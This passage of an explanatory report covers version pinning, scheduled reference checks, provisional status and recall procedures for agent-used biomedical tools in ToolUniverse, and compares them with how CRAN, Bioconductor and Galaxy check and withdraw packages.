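Users also supply inputs that nobody tested. NewReleases' *github mims-harvard/ToolUniverse v1.2.6* lists a fix for tools that search openFDA, a US government data service, for drug side effects. The tools had been "silently empty" when a call included an unknown parameter, so an agent that invented one could have concluded that nobody had reported side effects. Gao and colleagues give the openFDA tools as their example of wrappers whose records reviewers compare with the original source, but a comparison based on valid queries would not have found this fault.

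### Fixed versions

A fixed version is a numbered copy of the code that nobody changes after release. ToolUniverse numbers its releases, and its developers have deposited v1.3.1 in Zenodo, a public archive, so a researcher who wrote down the version number can run the same code years later. But the standard configuration on ToolUniverse's setup page fetches the newest release each time the program starts, so its users get both repairs and new faults quickly.

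Staying on an old release also carries a risk. According to NewReleases' *github mims-harvard/ToolUniverse v1.3.0*, ToolUniverse v1.3.0 fixed a vulnerability in a tool that runs Python code, which had let strangers run commands without logging in. Anyone who had pinned an affected release would still have had the vulnerability.

A version number for the whole platform also doesn't show which of its 2,777 tools changed. ToolUniverse's *Result Caching* describes how the platform can store results for reuse and label each one with a fingerprint computed from the tool's source code and input schema. When either changes, the fingerprint changes too, and the platform ignores the older results. The fingerprint could serve as a version number for each tool that updates automatically. It would miss the new BED routine, though, because the routine's code lies outside the tool, and it would miss a change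 in a remote model or database. A registry could add the versions of the dependencies to the fingerprint. For a live database, it can record the date of the call and the database's own release number, if there is one.

### Re-running reference cases on a schedule

ToolUniverse added a weekly health check in June 2026 that calls its tools against the live services. The check highlights new failures by comparing results with a list of tools already known to fail. This is sensible because maintainers tend to stop reading an alert that repeats the same names every week, but a tool on the list can develop a second fault without anyone noticing. According to NewReleases, the check led to repairs of tool schemas and of the tools for two outside services.

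A check that looks only for failed calls would pass the eleven-letter tool every week, but re-running the start codon case would catch it at once. Finding the reference cases is a larger job than running them, and computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Typical database queries take between 0.3 and 3 seconds, according to ToolUniverse. At the slowest of those speeds, running three reference cases for each of 2,777 tools (8,331 calls) would take about seven hours, although slower tools such as protein simulations would add to that.

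The interval between checks determines how many wrong answers a faulty tool returns before the next check. A fault that appears at a random moment goes unchecked for half the interval on average. If agents call the tool 200 times a day, it returns about 700 wrong answers with a weekly check and about 100 with a nightly check.

A re-run can fail even when the tool is correct. The service may be temporarily down, or a database may have corrected the record that supplied the answer. The registry can repeat the call later to rule out an outage, then compare the source's current record with the stored answer. Reference cases tied to a fixed version of the genome should need fewer corrections.

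### Bug reports and provisional status

ToolUniverse's documentation tells users to report bugs on the project's public GitHub issues page. These reports can reveal faults that the tests weren't designed to catch, but users seldom report faults that raise no error, and agents also file false reports. According to Tessl's *devtu fix tool*, a copy of the project's repair instructions, many bugs reported by agents come from confusion over the MCP interface, and the repairer should reproduce each one from the command line before changing any code. A useful report therefore needs the exact call, including every input.

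Another control is provisional status, which limits who may call a new tool until it has a track record. ToolUniverse does not document such a status for its main library, but its source code includes similar limits for tools that a machine's owner shares with other people. The owner gives them a share code and can remove an account, cap the number of runs or set an end date. A registry could put the same limits on a new tool and compare each answer with a second source while the limits apply. Comparing 100 calls would give about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of catching a fault that affects 3% of inputs.

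The first callers may all ask typical questions, which would make the record look better than it should. The registry also has to put the status in the tool's description, where a calling agent will read it.

### How CRAN, Bioconductor and Galaxy do it

People have maintained shared scientific software for decades. CRAN is the general archive of packages for the statistical language R, and Bioconductor is a similar library for biology. Galaxy, a web platform where scientists run analysis tools without programming, distributes those tools through its Tool Shed site.

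| Library | To get in | Checks afterwards | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAN | R's standard package check, and a person's review of new packages | Repeated checks on current versions of R under Linux, macOS and Windows | A deadline, then the archive |
| Bioconductor | Review as a new package, with no errors on Linux, Windows or Mac | Every 24 hours | A warning for about six months, then removal from current releases |
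| Galaxy | An account is enough for the Tool Shed; community collections review contributions | Depends on who maintains the tool | The owner can mark a tool as deprecated, and old versions generally stay installable |

Bioconductor's *Package End of Life Policy* sets out the most careful process for withdrawing a tool. The build system runs each package's examples, tutorials and tests every night. If a package stays broken for a long time, the core team gives its maintainer a final two weeks to fix it. If the maintainer doesn't, the team marks the package as deprecated, so that users see a warning when they load it, and notifies the maintainers of packages that depend on it. If the package is still broken after one release cycle, users can no longer install it in the normal way, but it remains in earlier releases and in the code archive. It can return only through review as a new package.

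CRAN moves faster. CRAN (2026) publishes its check results by package and by maintainer, and packages are archived if their maintainers don't fix a problem by the deadline. In December 2024 Pepijn de Vries discovered by accident that CRAN had archived his package CopernicusMarine. Simmons (2024), in *Establishing how a package violated CRAN policies*, pointed him to a public file that gave the reason, a breach of the policy on internet access. De Vries (2024) suspected that he wasn't receiving all of CRAN's emails. He had probably broken the rule that a package must fail gracefully with an informative message if an internet resource is unavailable or has changed. That rule would suit any registry of database wrappers.

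Removing a package also affects the packages that depend on it. In *Tales from Open Source Development II*, schochastics describes being given a deadline to fix his package after CRAN archived one that it used. *Resubmitting Archived Packages* discusses a case in which CRAN archived several dependent packages minutes after the first one because mail to their maintainer bounced. Each then needed a manual review to return. Many archived packages return. R Observatory's *Archived packages* counts 14,648 archivings in CRAN's history and 6,483 reversals, though one package can appear several times in both.

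Maintainers of dependent packages don't always react in time, even in Bioconductor. In *List of Deprecated Packages for Bioc3.21*, Revilla (2025) pointed out two packages in the then-current release that were failing checks because a dependency was no longer available.

The schedule of these routine checks is worth copying, but they mostly re-run a package's own tests, so a library of agent-created tools also needs reference cases.

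### Tools without a maintainer

Nightly checks, warnings, archives of old versions and notices to dependants all carry over to agent-created tools, because software can do most of the work. Notices require each tool to declare which other tools it calls. However, no core team could write individually to the makers of thousands of tools. Bioconductor adds 100 to 150 packages a year, while ToolUniverse would add 2,600 tools a year at its recent rate of about 50 a week, although a package usually contains far more than one tool.

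Practices that depend on a maintainer's reply don't carry over to agent-created tools. In *Deprecated Packages for upcoming Release 3.23*, Bioconductor's team reports contacting the maintainers on its April 2026 list several times and getting either no reply or a bounced email. An agent that made a tool and finished its task can't be contacted, and the person who ran it may never have read the code. Registries of such tools therefore need a rule that doesn't require a reply. If a tool fails a reference case for any reason other than an outage, the registry should suspend it. Anyone, including another agent, may then submit a repair, and the repaired tool must take the acceptance test again.

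The grace period should also depend on the type of failure. Six months of warnings is reasonable for a package that no longer builds, because its users can see that something is wrong. A tool that returns plausible wrong answers should be disabled the same day, because its users may not notice the errors.

Maintainers can also write their own rules as tests. Galaxy Project's *A repository for both humans and AI agents* (June 2026) describes how the developers of galaxy-tool-refactor, a toolkit for checking and upgrading Galaxy tools, worked with coding agents. They found that written conventions slowly become false without anybody noticing, so they replaced them with tests wherever they could. One test fails if the documentation cites a section that doesn't exist, and another fails if packages released together have different version numbers. People, agents and the automated check on each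 pull request all use the same script to run the main quality checks. The toolkit is still in pre-release, and its developers offer this as experience rather than a proven method.

ToolUniverse could use the first kind of test. Its May release notes include repairs to 16 skills with broken or outdated references to tools. To catch broken references, a test could look up every tool name in every skill whenever the library withdraws a tool. The rule that positions count from 1 could also become a start codon test for every tool that takes a genomic interval and returns DNA.

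### Recalling the nine-base tool

Suppose version 1 of the sequence tool was correct and version 2 introduced the missing-base error. A laboratory's log contains the variant analysis from the previous section and some other work.

| Call | Tool and version | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sequence, version 1 | 301, 310 | ten letters |
| 2 | Sequence, version 2 | 201, 212 | TGGCTGTTTAC |
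| 3 | Change a letter | output of call 2, ninth letter to G | TGGCTGTTGAC |
| 4 | Translate and compare | outputs of calls 2 and 3 | phenylalanine becomes leucine |
| 5 | Write to shared notes | output of call 4 | a note about the variant |
| 6 | Sequence, version 2 | 5001, 15000 | 9,999 letters |
| 7 | Share of G and C | output of call 6 | 41.3% |

The recall then goes as follows:

1. A maintainer runs the start codon case and gets TG instead of ATG, which confirms the fault.
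2. The maintainer runs the same case on every stored version and finds that only version 2 fails.
3. The library withdraws version 2 and publishes a notice with the tool's name, the faulty version and the failed case.
4. The laboratory searches its log for version 2 and finds calls 2 and 6. Call 1 needs no attention.
5. It repeats both calls with the repaired tool. Call 2 now returns ATGGCTGTTTAC, and call 6 returns 10,000 letters.
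6. It repeats the later calls that used those outputs. Call 4 now reports no change to the protein. Call 7 still returns 41.3%, so that branch ends there.
7. It corrects the shared note and looks for anyone who read it, such as the agent that added the variant to a list for laboratory testing.
8. The library adds the start codon case to its scheduled tests.

Step 6 relies on the log linking each input to an earlier output. Gao and colleagues describe their optional logging hooks as recording calls and their arguments, but not these links. Without the links, the laboratory could still rerun version 2 on 201 and 212 to recover the eleven letters, then search later inputs for them. Eleven letters would seldom match by chance. The search would miss the result if the agent had put it into its own words, and it would be impossible if nobody had kept version 2.

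Step 3 is hard because ToolUniverse's maintainers have no list of people to warn. In the project's public introduction, Gao and colleagues promise that the platform runs locally and collects nothing, which protects users whose queries might reveal a patient's variant. Each copy could still notify its user if it downloaded a list of withdrawn versions and compared it with its own log. No biomedical agent platform appears to document such a feature, or any other way of telling users that a past result came from a withdrawn tool. Old copies also stay on users' machines. Gao and colleagues tell users to remove an outdated ToolUniverse build from the extensions directory of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app. That build fails to start, but an old copy that did start would still offer the withdrawn tool.

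Logging is off unless the user turns it on, and little else can replace it. ToolUniverse's *FileSaveHook* describes an optional feature that saves outputs as files, by default in a temporary folder. Its sample configuration saves only outputs longer than 1,000 characters, so the eleven letters from call 2 would not be saved. If users chose to store results for reuse, those are more helpful, because ToolUniverse's record for each one includes a version and a creation time. The record has no field for the project or for later calls that used the result, so the laboratory might find the eleven letters but not the note about the variant.

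Without a log or stored results, the laboratory has only dates to identify the affected analyses. If its setup fetched the newest release at every start, the date of an analysis suggests which version was available, but not whether the analysis called the sequence tool. Suppose the laboratory ran 500 analyses while version 2 was current, and 40 of them used the tool. A log would let it repeat only those 40. Otherwise it has to repeat all 500 or search saved conversations for the tool's name. That search would miss the second agent's list of variants, because that agent only read the note.
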